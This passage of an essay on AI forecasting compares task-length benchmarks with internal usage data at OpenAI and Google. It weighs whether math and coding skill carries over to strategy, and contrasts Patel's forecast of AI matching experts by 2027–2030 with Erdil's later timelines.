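*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison inside companies. Well-known forecasts measure AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, mostly tasks a computer can mark. Data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI show that it finishes much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that models could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

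Training on checkable skills could still improve open-ended ability even as the gap between them grows, if the checkable skills improve much faster. A better test would be to measure one model's strategy in an unfamiliar simulation, train the model only on mathematics and programming, and measure its strategy again. Comparing different models can't separate the effect of that training from the effects of differences in size, pretraining text and other practice.

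Narayanan expects AI to take over any task people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. Much of strategy is work of that kind. He accepts that the weaknesses his group found in creativity and judgement could disappear soon.

### Two forecasts

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. For this to happen, skill at mathematics has to carry over to AI research, where a new idea either makes training more efficient or doesn't. It doesn't have to carry over to strategy, because automated researchers would then invent better ways of learning that work in every field.

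Patel supports this with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research has needed little new theory. This answer is reasonable for AI research but less reassuring for strategy, where choosing the question is often the main difficulty.

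Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data could keep improving AI for long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts the same probability above 50%.

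The disagreement affects how much the sceptics' dilemma matters. If Patel is right, automated researchers may soon build systems that learn as much from one failed company as a person does, which would make the shortage of trials far less serious. If Erdil is right, developers may depend for another decade or more on the written record, imperfect simulators and whatever real results they can collect. More efficient learning would reduce the number of trials needed but wouldn't make each one faster, so a company that sells yearly contracts would still have to wait a year to find out how many customers renew.
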